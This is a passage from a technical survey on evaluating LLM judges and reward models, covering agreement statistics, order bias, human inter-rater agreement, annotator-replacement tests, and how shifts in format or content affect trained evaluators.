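D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the pool, regardless of response. Interval alpha measures disagreement as the squared difference between two ratings. The eight ratings in the example form 28 pairs with an average squared difference of 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or about 0.71. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also uses alpha to measure how consistent an evaluator's ratings are when it rates the same item several times.

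Correlation leaves out the overall level of the scores. The Pearson correlation is:

r = Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √[Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)²]

where h̄ and ē are the two average scores. Spearman correlation, written ρ, applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Both equal 1 for the strict evaluator, because subtracting a point from every score changes neither the order nor the spacing.

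The table adds an evaluator that scores two responses exactly right and reverses the top two.

| Statistic | Always one point low (1, 2, 3, 4) | Top two reversed (2, 3, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Interval alpha | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.80 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.80 |

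Which evaluator is better depends on the use. A developer who wants to pick the best response needs scores that put the responses in the right order, and only the strict evaluator identifies the best one. Spearman correlation suits this purpose, as does Pearson correlation when the distances between scores also matter. A developer who discards every response below 3 needs scores at the right level. With the strict evaluator, they would discard a response that people scored 3, while with the other evaluator they would make no mistakes. Weighted kappa or interval alpha suits this case. Plain kappa is for labels with no order, such as types of error, and alpha is the natural choice with several raters or incomplete ratings.

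A constant gap between an evaluator's scores and human ratings is easy to correct by adding the same amount to every score, so it is useful to report the average difference alongside the correlation. In practice, the statistics often give similar results. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found broadly similar patterns in Pearson correlation, kappa and alpha across several prompted models, but noted that none of these statistics explains much about why an evaluator and people disagree.

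### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low despite high agreement if one label is much more common than the others. Suppose people accept 95 of 100 responses and the evaluator also accepts 95, but people accepted all five that it rejects. The two agree on 90 responses. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for this reason. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. In the example above, PABAK would be 0.80 and AC1 would be 0.89. But that evaluator missed all five responses that people rejected, so the two high values are misleading and the low kappa is justified. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha.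 For an evaluator meant to catch rare failures, the share of failures it catches is more informative than any of these measures.

The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 evaluators on MT-Bench and found that exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by kappa, had exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. The study attributes this gap to a balanced mix of the labels A, B and tie, but balance lowers chance agreement. With three equally common labels, p_c would be 0.33 and kappa 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 implies a p_c of about 0.69, which requires one label to be far more common than the rest, unless the two figures come from different sets of items.

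### Pairwise accuracy and response order

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which the evaluator chooses the response that people preferred. It can give credit for luck, because an evaluator that favours whichever response comes first will be right whenever the better response happens to be there. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count only pairs that the evaluator gets right both times:

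Consistent accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[v(aᵢ, bᵢ) = tᵢ and v(bᵢ, aᵢ) = m(tᵢ)]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two responses, v is the evaluator's verdict ("A" for the response shown first, "B" for the one shown second), and tᵢ is the human choice in the original order. The function m exchanges A and B because the preferred response changes position when the order is swapped. Where ties are allowed, *LLMAdBench* (2026) specifies that a tie must remain a tie after the swap.

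Suppose an evaluator judges 60 of 100 pairs correctly in both orders and picks whichever response comes first in the other 40. If the better response originally comes first in 25 of those 40, accuracy is 85% in the original order and 75% after the swap. Consistent accuracy, which counts only the pairs judged correctly in both orders, is 60%.

Comparing published figures is risky because papers use different scoring rules. Singh and colleagues report consistent accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran most of their pairwise tests in both orders and reported the better of the two results, which would be 85% in the example, so their 8-billion-parameter evaluator's average accuracy of 80.9% is somewhat generous. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. The baseline also depends on the rule. An evaluator that guesses at random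 scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on consistent accuracy, while one that always picks the first response scores 0 on consistent accuracy.

Low consistency does not always mean a poor evaluator. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), verdicts change with the order of the responses mostly when the two are close in quality, so consistent accuracy will be lower on a test full of near-equal pairs than on a test of lopsided ones. The paper also cites evidence that evaluators with much lower agreement on individual pairs can still rank systems almost exactly as people do, because a consistent bias can distort scores without changing the ranking.

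### Expert ratings of conceptual arguments

Choosing a statistic is harder when the ratings are fine-grained and no answer key exists. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* explains in detail how it chose one under these conditions. It describes LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset behind the conceptual reasoning evaluator. The September 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 texts that each argued for a position. Epoch AI now lists 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings.

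Six people rated the critiques in the 2025 version. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951, so agreement with these ratings is largely agreement with Cooper. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, including 209 that Cooper also rated, and the other four people rated between 25 and 130 each. Rating a short critique usually took 5 to 15 minutes.

The rubric has seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality:** how much the position depends on the claims under attack.
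- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether the critique sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good the critique is, starting from strength multiplied by centrality.

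The raters often disagreed about whether a critique made a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so the dataset's creators use only the product of strength and centrality for scoring.

One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4, a large model from 2025, gave it 0.9. In another critique, which starts with the same sentence, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true also endorses her moral beliefs. The experts rated that critique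 between 0.95 and 1.

The dataset's creators avoided average squared error because a model can lower it just by giving less extreme answers. Suppose that every human rating is 0 or 1 and a model is right 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.2 if it answers 0 or 1, but about 0.16 if it answers 0.17 or 0.83, even though its answers are closer to the correct rating than to the wrong one no more often. Only a few of the best models of the time did better than always guessing the average rating.

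They instead used a weighted pairwise ranking error. For two critiques of the same position, with human overall ratings hᵢ > hⱼ, the loss is:

- 0 if the evaluator also rates i higher;
- (hᵢ − hⱼ)/2 if it rates them equally;
- hᵢ − hⱼ if it rates j higher.

The final score averages the error over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Suppose three critiques have human ratings of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43. An evaluator that scores them 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 reverses only the last two, whose human ratings differ by 0.02, so its error is 0.02/3, or about 0.007. An evaluator that scores them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 reverses only the first two, whose human ratings differ by 0.45, so its error is 0.45/3 = 0.15. Each evaluator gets one comparison in three wrong, but the first evaluator's mistake is trivial and may not be a mistake, given how imprecise human ratings are.

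Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on this measure, and GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, had 0.080. Among untrained small models, Qwen3-4B had 0.142, Phi-4 had 0.162 and Qwen3-8B had 0.164, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. Phi-4 did best in Laddha and colleagues' test of checking answers against a reference, but on these arguments it did only slightly better than random ratings. The comparison is rough because the small models ran in compressed form.

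The measure excludes positions with only one critique, which were 163 of the 442. The error for random ratings depends on how far apart the human ratings are, so results from two datasets are not comparable. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change the result, which is a drawback if an evaluator's 0.9 needs to mean the same as an expert's. Epoch AI reports the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average expert rating, which uses every critique but has the same drawback.

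The creators also warn that the source of a critique is a clue to its quality. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak. Long critiques by the creators were almost always strong. An evaluator could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique. The software hid the source from the raters, but they could often guess it. This is a bigger danger for a fine-tuned evaluator than for a prompted one, because fine-tuning on part of the dataset gives the model many chances to learn the link between source and quality. Testing how well the evaluator ranks critiques from a single source would help detect whether it relies on this link.

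### How far people agree with each other

An evaluator's agreement score means little unless we also know how well humans agree with each other on the same items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) calculates kappa for all ten pairs of its five annotators and compares the evaluator's kappa with the range of those ten values.

LMCA also compares raters using a second measure, a weighted average of the errors across the rubric. On the 209 critiques that both people rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The people who rated the shared sample of 52 critiques spent seven or eight hours discussing it. Their initial ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final average, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away. This comparison slightly favours the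 human raters because each person's ratings count towards the average. Different readings of the text caused most of the large disagreements, and discussion resolved all but three of them.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows how an evaluator's results change with human agreement. Its dataset, UPHELD, consists of conversations written by professional script writers. At each turn, five annotators compared the writer's continuation with one from a model. They rated the similarity of content from 1 to 5 and the style on three levels, and said whether the model's continuation was reasonable. Their average kappa was only 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

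The table shows how often a prompted evaluator matched the label that most annotators chose. The "Annotators" column appears to be the average share of annotators who chose that label.

| Annotators who agreed | Annotators | Evaluator, 1–5 scale | Evaluator, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four of five | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

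The evaluator did much better on items where people agreed, so a single average partly reflects how many disputed items a test contains. Human disagreement does not explain all of the evaluator's errors, though. On the 1–5 scale, it missed 37% of the labels on which all five people agreed, and the gap between it and the annotators was widest on those labels. The yes-or-no figures are higher partly because with two options there are fewer ways to be wrong.

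Subasic and colleagues also found that the evaluator agreed less with human ratings when it was given the human annotators' instructions than when it was given separately written prompts. On content, the evaluator's 1–5 scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. That measure has an advantage here because the annotators were rating similarity.

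### Testing whether an evaluator can replace a person

These comparisons do not establish how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an evaluator represents a group of human annotators about as well as one of the group's members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

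The test leaves out one annotator, j, and measures how closely the evaluator and annotator j each match the remaining people on every item. For labels, closeness is the share of the others who gave the same label. For scores, it is the negative of the root mean squared difference. The test then calculates two proportions:

- ρⱼᶠ, the share of items on which the evaluator matches the others at least as well as annotator j does;
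- ρⱼʰ, the share of items on which annotator j matches them at least as well as the evaluator does.

Suppose three people score a response 4, 4 and 2, and the evaluator scores it 4. When the test leaves out the person who gave 2, the evaluator's score matches the other two and that person's score is two points away from them, so the item counts only for the evaluator. When it leaves out someone who gave 4, that person and the evaluator have the same score and are equally close to the others, so the item counts for both.

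The evaluator beats annotator j if a t-test supports:

ρⱼᶠ > ρⱼʰ − ε

The allowance ε reflects that an evaluator costs less than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The evaluator passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the annotators. A pass therefore does not mean that the evaluator is as good as a person. With ε at 0.2, an evaluator with ρⱼᶠ = 0.70 against an expert's 0.85 could pass given enough items.

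The average of ρⱼᶠ over all annotators gives a score for comparing evaluators. An evaluator gets a perfect score of 1 if it always gives the annotators' majority label, or their average score when the ratings are numerical. No individual annotator is likely to do this, so an evaluator can represent a group better than its members do.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, none of them trained as evaluators. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of eight language datasets with fixed labels or scores, Llama-3.1 on three and Mistral-7B on one. None of the models passed on MT-Bench comparisons or on SummEval, a set of expert-rated news summaries.

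SummEval also produced a conflict between statistics. Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12) but the highest average advantage (0.62), while GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) but an average advantage of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven spread of scores. If most summaries deserve a high score, an evaluator that gives nearly all of them a high score will be close to the experts but useless for ranking, because it doesn't tell good summaries from bad ones.

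The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the evaluator's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The evaluator passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, and alpha may fall by at most 0.06.

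A random evaluator can pass this test when people barely agree, because replacing one noisy rating with another changes little. In simulations, this happened only when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Their recent results cover untrained small models. The following counts are somewhat generous because a model passed if any of up to five prompting methods succeeded.

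| Model | Datasets passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2 of 17 |

The models were not all tested on the same datasets, since some can only read text. Across all 18 models, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with a standard reasoning prompt. The task mattered more than the prompt. All 11 text models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion.

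### How study design can inflate agreement

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 rated radio messages from nine models playing an air traffic controller, and a human expert re-scored 180 of them on the same 1–5 scale. GPT-5.5's and the expert's overall ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.67, a Pearson correlation of 0.71 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.60. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but several features of the study's design probably raised or distorted the measured agreement.

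The expert's form showed GPT-5.5's scores next to the blank fields. People tend to adjust their answers towards a number they have just seen, and Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the agreement. They also had only one expert, so they could not measure how closely two experts would agree.

The choice of messages also affects the correlation. For each model, the researchers selected ten messages that GPT-5.5 had rated highly, five that it had rated in the middle and five that it had rated poorly. This was a reasonable way to find out whether an expert would also reject the bad ones, but a wider spread of scores raises correlation even when the errors stay the same. Suppose the expert's score equals the evaluator's score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is s/√(s² + 1),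 which is 0.71 when s is 1 and 0.89 when s is 2. A correlation from a sample chosen this way therefore does not show what the correlation would be on ordinary output.

The expert was also more lenient than GPT-5.5, by 0.79 points on average. The gap widened as GPT-5.5's ratings fell, from 0.40 for messages it rated 4 or 5 to 0.91 for those it rated about 3 and 1.44 for those it rated 1 or 2. Adding 0.79 to every GPT-5.5 score would therefore not make the two sets of ratings match. Some of this widening would occur even if the expert were more lenient by a constant amount, because the messages GPT-5.5 rated lowest include some it marked down by mistake, and the expert would rate these higher.

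Averaging also makes agreement look better. When the researchers compared average scores for the nine models instead of scores for individual messages, the Spearman correlation between GPT-5.5 and the expert rose from 0.67 to 0.86, because random errors on single messages largely cancel out. The 0.86 correlation is relevant for choosing a model, and the 0.67 correlation for deciding whether to send a particular message.

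Leaving out hard cases has a similar effect. Krumdick and colleagues asked three annotators to mark each answer as correct or incorrect and dropped the 14% of cases without a clear consensus. This gives a cleaner test of correctness, but the measured agreement does not apply to ambiguous answers. They also divided the remaining questions by whether the evaluator could answer them. In pairwise comparisons where GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had not. An overall figure would depend mainly on how many questions of each kind the test included.

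### Human ratings and GPT-4 ratings as the reference

Wang and colleagues compared evaluators' ratings with human and GPT-4 ratings on two benchmarks, BiGGen Bench and FLASK. The table shows Pearson correlations for some of the ten models. The SFR-Judge models are Wang and colleagues' own evaluators.

| Model | BiGGen, human | BiGGen, GPT-4 | FLASK, human | FLASK, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
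| SFR-Judge-70B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| SFR-Judge-12B | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Themis-8B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Nine of the ten models agreed more with GPT-4 than with people on both benchmarks. Averaged over all ten, the difference in correlation was 0.12 on BiGGen Bench and 0.05 on FLASK. One possible reason is that GPT-4's ratings vary less at random than human ratings, which would raise any good evaluator's correlation with GPT-4. Another is that the evaluators, especially those trained on GPT-4's ratings, share its rating tendencies. These figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but in either case a correlation with GPT-4 is a poor estimate of the correlation with people.

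The choice of reference ratings can also change which evaluator scores higher. On BiGGen Bench, the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge agreed with human ratings slightly more than the 12-billion-parameter version did (0.59 versus 0.57), but it agreed less with GPT-4's ratings.

SFR-Judge-70B averaged 0.76 in Wang and colleagues' overall comparison and GPT-4o averaged 0.75, but GPT-4 supplied four of the six sets of reference ratings. On the two sets of human ratings, GPT-4o tied with SFR-Judge-70B once and beat it once. SFR-Judge-70B's higher average came from Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 wrote the reference scores and SFR-Judge-70B reached 0.93 to GPT-4o's 0.82. The correlations above 0.9 that Chiang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues obtained on Feedback Bench also measure agreement with GPT-4. Such agreement calls for further caution because GPT-4's references can be wrong. Krumdick and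 colleagues checked its reference answers for 40 MT-Bench questions in mathematics and reasoning, and in 15 of them either the answer was wrong or the reasoning did not support it.

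## Changes of content and changes of format

An evaluator's agreement with reference ratings on a test set shows only that it can judge material like that test set. In use, the questions, the responses and the prompt may all differ from those in the training data. If accuracy falls, the remedy depends on which of these differences caused it. New kinds of responses may require new ratings, which are expensive, whereas software can rewrite the old examples to fit a new prompt template at almost no cost.

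### What can change between training and use

Adding the prompt template and the reading of the verdict to the earlier notation gives:

v = D(M(T(c, q, r₁, …, rₙ)))

T is the template, M is the model and D is the rule for reading the verdict from the model's output. A change of content alters the rubric c, the question q or the responses r, and a change of format alters T or D.

| What changes | Example | Do the old reference ratings still apply? |
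|---|---|---|
| Questions | School algebra in training, contract law in use | No |
| Models that wrote the responses | 2024 models in training, 2026 models in use | No |
| Rubric | Accuracy in training, politeness in use | No |
| Input format | The rubric moves from above the response to below it | Yes |
| Output format | "Yes" or "no" becomes "1" or "0" | Yes, once converted |

The last column suggests a rule for doubtful cases. A change affects only the format if a careful rater who saw both versions would have no reason to rate them differently. Rewording a rubric is therefore a change of format as long as the standard stays the same.

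A change of evaluation scheme counts as a change of format, since the evaluator can judge the same responses under either scheme. However, reference ratings can be converted only from scores to preferences. Scores of 4 and 2 imply a preference for the first response, but the scores cannot be recovered from that preference.

Earlier work on reward models divided content in much the same way. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguished "prompt shift" from "response shift", where "prompt" means the user's question and not the template around it. They tested prompt shift by training scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles, and response shift by keeping the questions and replacing the responses with new ones from Llama 3 models. Ordinary reward models and the scorers implicit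 in DPO-trained models were about equally accurate on familiar data. Both lost accuracy on a mixture of unfamiliar datasets, where the ordinary reward model did better in over 90% of comparisons.

### Translations, conversations and reasoning traces

A translation can change the format or the content, depending on which part of the prompt it affects. Translating only the template's instructions from English to German changes the format, because the evaluator still judges the same material. Translating the question and the response can change the content. A correct sum stays correct in any language, but a translator can repair a clumsy sentence or spoil a joke, and then the original rating for style no longer applies. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) treats a change of language as a shift in the question, the response or both, which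 makes it a change of content. Translated questions and responses can serve as a test of format only after someone has checked that the ratings still hold.

Expanding a single exchange into a conversation usually changes both content and format. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) separated some of the effects of these changes, though they tested models that answer questions, not evaluators. They divided each instruction into short pieces. For example, they split a word problem about making snowballs into separate statements about the goal, the number made per hour and the number that melt. The models received the original instruction whole, the pieces as a list in one message, or one piece per turn.

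The list is a control because it contains the rewording but has no turns. A model that succeeds with the list and fails in the conversation therefore has trouble with the gradual delivery, not the wording. The 15 models averaged about 90% with the whole instruction and 65% when it arrived over several turns.

An evaluator could judge responses to the same three versions, but the conversation also contains the model's earlier replies. If each reply is just "Understood", the content is nearly the same as in the list, but replies the model writes freely may contain mistakes that a rater could reasonably count against it. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) states that evaluators built mainly for single exchanges do notably worse on longer dialogues. Real dialogues also differ from single exchanges in what people say, so this does not show that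 format is the cause. *TurnWise* (2026) addresses a similar problem for answering models by comparing a model's response in a conversation with its response to an equivalent single prompt.

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer. Showing it to the evaluator may look like a change of format, because the answer and its correctness stay the same. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had prompted evaluators judge the same answers with and without the trace. Of the answers to 500 factual questions, 23.2% were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers without the trace and 88.0% with it, and its agreement with the correct labels fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the trace.

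Adding a trace changes the content, even though the reference label stays the same, because the trace gives the evaluator new evidence. A careful rater could use it to find a mistake, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. The results also depend on how many answers are correct. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% with the trace, but 94% of those answers were correct and the model accepted 99% of them.

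If the trace replaces the answer, the old ratings no longer apply, because poor reasoning can end in a correct answer. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that process reward models, which score a solution step by step, struggled to score traces when they had been trained on polished final responses. They attributed this partly to a mismatch in structure and formatting, but traces also contain abandoned attempts and revised assumptions, so the content differs too.

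As a check, Zou and colleagues selected 1,000 training examples using a 72-billion-parameter scorer, which judged either the traces or the final responses. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the examples chosen by final response scored slightly higher, with 77.8% against 77.0% on one mathematics test and 36.7% against 33.3% on another. The second test has only 30 problems, so the gap there is a single problem. The experiment gives little support to the explanation and does not separate the effect of format from that of content.

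### Changing the format alone

The clean test of format transfer changes only the format and keeps the content and reference ratings fixed. Researchers put rated items that were not in the training data into both the training template and a new one. The base model and the trained evaluator judge every item in both versions. Because c, q and r are identical, any difference between an evaluator's two sets of verdicts comes from the format or from random variation. Judging the items twice in the training template shows how large the random variation is.

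Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, give a formal version of this test for reward models. If x̃ and ỹ are a question and response with the same meaning as x and y, a reliable scorer should satisfy:

s(x, y) ≈ s(x̃, ỹ)

Exact equivalence is hard to achieve. Putting quotation marks around a response does not alter its meaning, but a rater could fairly call it worse style and take off a point. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly make the same kind of change to a good response and a bad one, and check that the scorer still ranks the good one higher. Any loss of style affects both responses equally, so it gives no reason to reverse the ranking.

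One of their tests shows that format can also vary inside a response. In the mathematics pairs of a widely used benchmark, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts without changing the template or the mathematics, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Different models lay out their answers differently, so changing which models write the responses usually changes the layout somewhat too.

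The opposite design keeps the template fixed and changes the content. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses prompt pairs built this way to find the parts of a model that respond to content.

### The retained share of the gain

The fixed-content test gives four results, one for each combination of model and format. The simplest summary is the trained evaluator's fall in accuracy between the old format and the new one. However, the new format may be harder for every model, including the base model. The retained share of the gain corrects for this:

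retained share = (S_trained,new − S_base,new) / (S_trained,old − S_base,old)

S is any measure of agreement on which higher is better, such as accuracy or correlation. The numerator is the improvement over the base model on the new format, and the denominator is the improvement on the old one. In these three invented cases, the trained evaluator always falls from 80% to 70%:

| Base model, old format | Base model, new format | Gain, old format | Gain, new format | Retained share |
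|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points | 1.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 points | 10 points | 0.5 |
| 60% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points | 0 |

In the top row, the new format is harder for both models, but training keeps its full benefit. In the bottom row, the base model would do as well as the trained model on the new format, so training brings no benefit there. A share above 1 means training helped more on the new format than on the old one, and a negative share means it made the model worse than its base on the new format.

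The ratio is unreliable when the original gain is small. If two models differ in correctness on a fifth of 500 items, the standard error of the gain is about 2 percentage points, so a gain of 20 points is a safe denominator but a gain of 3 points is not. Unreadable verdicts can also distort the ratio. If the base model fails to give a readable score in the old format, much of the gain there comes from learning the output format, which may not be needed in the new format. It is therefore best to report all four results and the share of unreadable verdicts alongside the ratio.

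*PromptOps* (2026) uses a similar comparison for prompted evaluators. It measures how much optimised prompts improve on a fixed initial prompt, both before and after an induced distribution shift. Immediately after the shift, the improvement shrank in all twelve configurations, and some individual runs did worse than the initial prompt.

### A controlled study of content change

Singh and colleagues provide the most carefully controlled evidence on changes of content. They describe the input to a pairwise evaluator as a draw from two distributions:

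X = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions and R is the distribution of responses. R appears twice because the evaluator sees two responses. Separating Q from R allows one to change while the other stays fixed.

Their main dataset, DeepScaleR, has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They sorted nine response-writing models into a weak and a strong group by how often each solved the problems. The weak models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17–26%, and the strong models, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42–50%. The strong models are mostly newer, so moving from weak to strong responses imitates what happens to an evaluator as other models improve. All nine are well behind current models.

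The researchers trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, on rationales and verdicts from GPT-4o. They used SFT, DPO and an equal mixture of the two losses. They did not train any evaluator on responses from its own base model, because models may rate their own writing more highly. The weak and strong test sets contain the same questions, so a difference in results between them cannot come from one set having harder questions.

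The metrics are differences in consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the evaluator judges it correctly in both orders. In the table, J_w and J_s are evaluators trained on weak and strong responses, and A_w and A_s are an evaluator's accuracies on weak and strong responses. The ranges cover every base model and recipe on the mathematics problems.

| Metric | Formula | Result in percentage points |
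|---|---|---|
| FutureProof: effect of moving to stronger responses | A_s(J_w) − A_w(J_w) | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage: benefit of retraining on strong responses | A_s(J_s) − A_s(J_w) | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| BackCompatibility: effect of replacing the old evaluator on weak responses | A_w(J_s) − A_w(J_w) | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| CompatibilityShift: effect of moving back to weaker responses | A_w(J_s) − A_s(J_s) | −3.4 to +1.9 |
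| QuestionGen: effect of moving to unseen questions | A_unseen(J) − A_seen(J) | −10.2 to +0.6 |

QuestionGen compares new responses to questions from the training data with responses to questions outside it. Both sets of responses come from the group of models on which the evaluator trained.

All nine evaluators trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that such evaluators do not generalise to newer models. But the untrained base models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses, which suggests that the mistakes of strong models are harder to spot for any evaluator. The published accuracies also make it possible to calculate the retained share, here for a change of content instead of format:

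| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof (points) | Retained share, weak to strong | Retained share, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
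| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

In six of the nine cases, at least 98% of the gain from training carried over to the strong responses. The evaluators became less accurate, but mostly because the task became harder.

By retained share, the move from strong to weak responses is also the harder one, although Singh and colleagues conclude the opposite because accuracy falls further from weak to strong. Evaluators trained on strong responses kept only 53–92% of their gain on weak ones, less in every row than the share kept in the other direction. Weak responses are easier for base models to judge, which hides part of this loss in accuracy. The difference in points is the right measure for a developer who needs to know how accurate the evaluator will be, but the retained share is better for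 finding out whether what the model learned in training still helps.

Retraining on strong responses helped in every case, so the evaluators still had something to learn from them. According to the study's text, the largest improvement was 7.6 points, for Mistral-24B with DPO, but the detailed results list that figure for Ministral-8B with the mixture of SFT and DPO, and only 4.4 points for Mistral-24B with DPO. According to the text, larger evaluators benefit more from retraining with DPO, but in the detailed results the two 8-billion-parameter models improved by 7.0 and 4.3 points.

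Singh and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive remedy, continuing to train the old DPO evaluators on strong responses. FutureProof improved for all three. For Ministral-8B, however, the gap between strong and weak responses narrowed only because accuracy on weak responses, the evaluator's original task, fell from 56.4% to 55.3%, while accuracy on strong responses stayed at about 54.9%.

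Models scored lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. SFT usually lost the fewest points, but it had also gained the fewest from training. When trained and tested on weak responses, Mistral-24B lost 4.7 points with SFT and 8.0 with DPO. On questions from the training data, SFT had gained 11.2 points over the base model and DPO 35.6, so SFT kept 58% of its gain on unseen questions and DPO kept 78%.

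The study repeated the experiments with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas. Evaluators trained on weak responses again did worse on strong ones, but by only 0.1 to 1.8 points. How well an evaluator handles new responses therefore seems to depend on the subject, and a result from olympiad mathematics may overstate the problem in other subjects.

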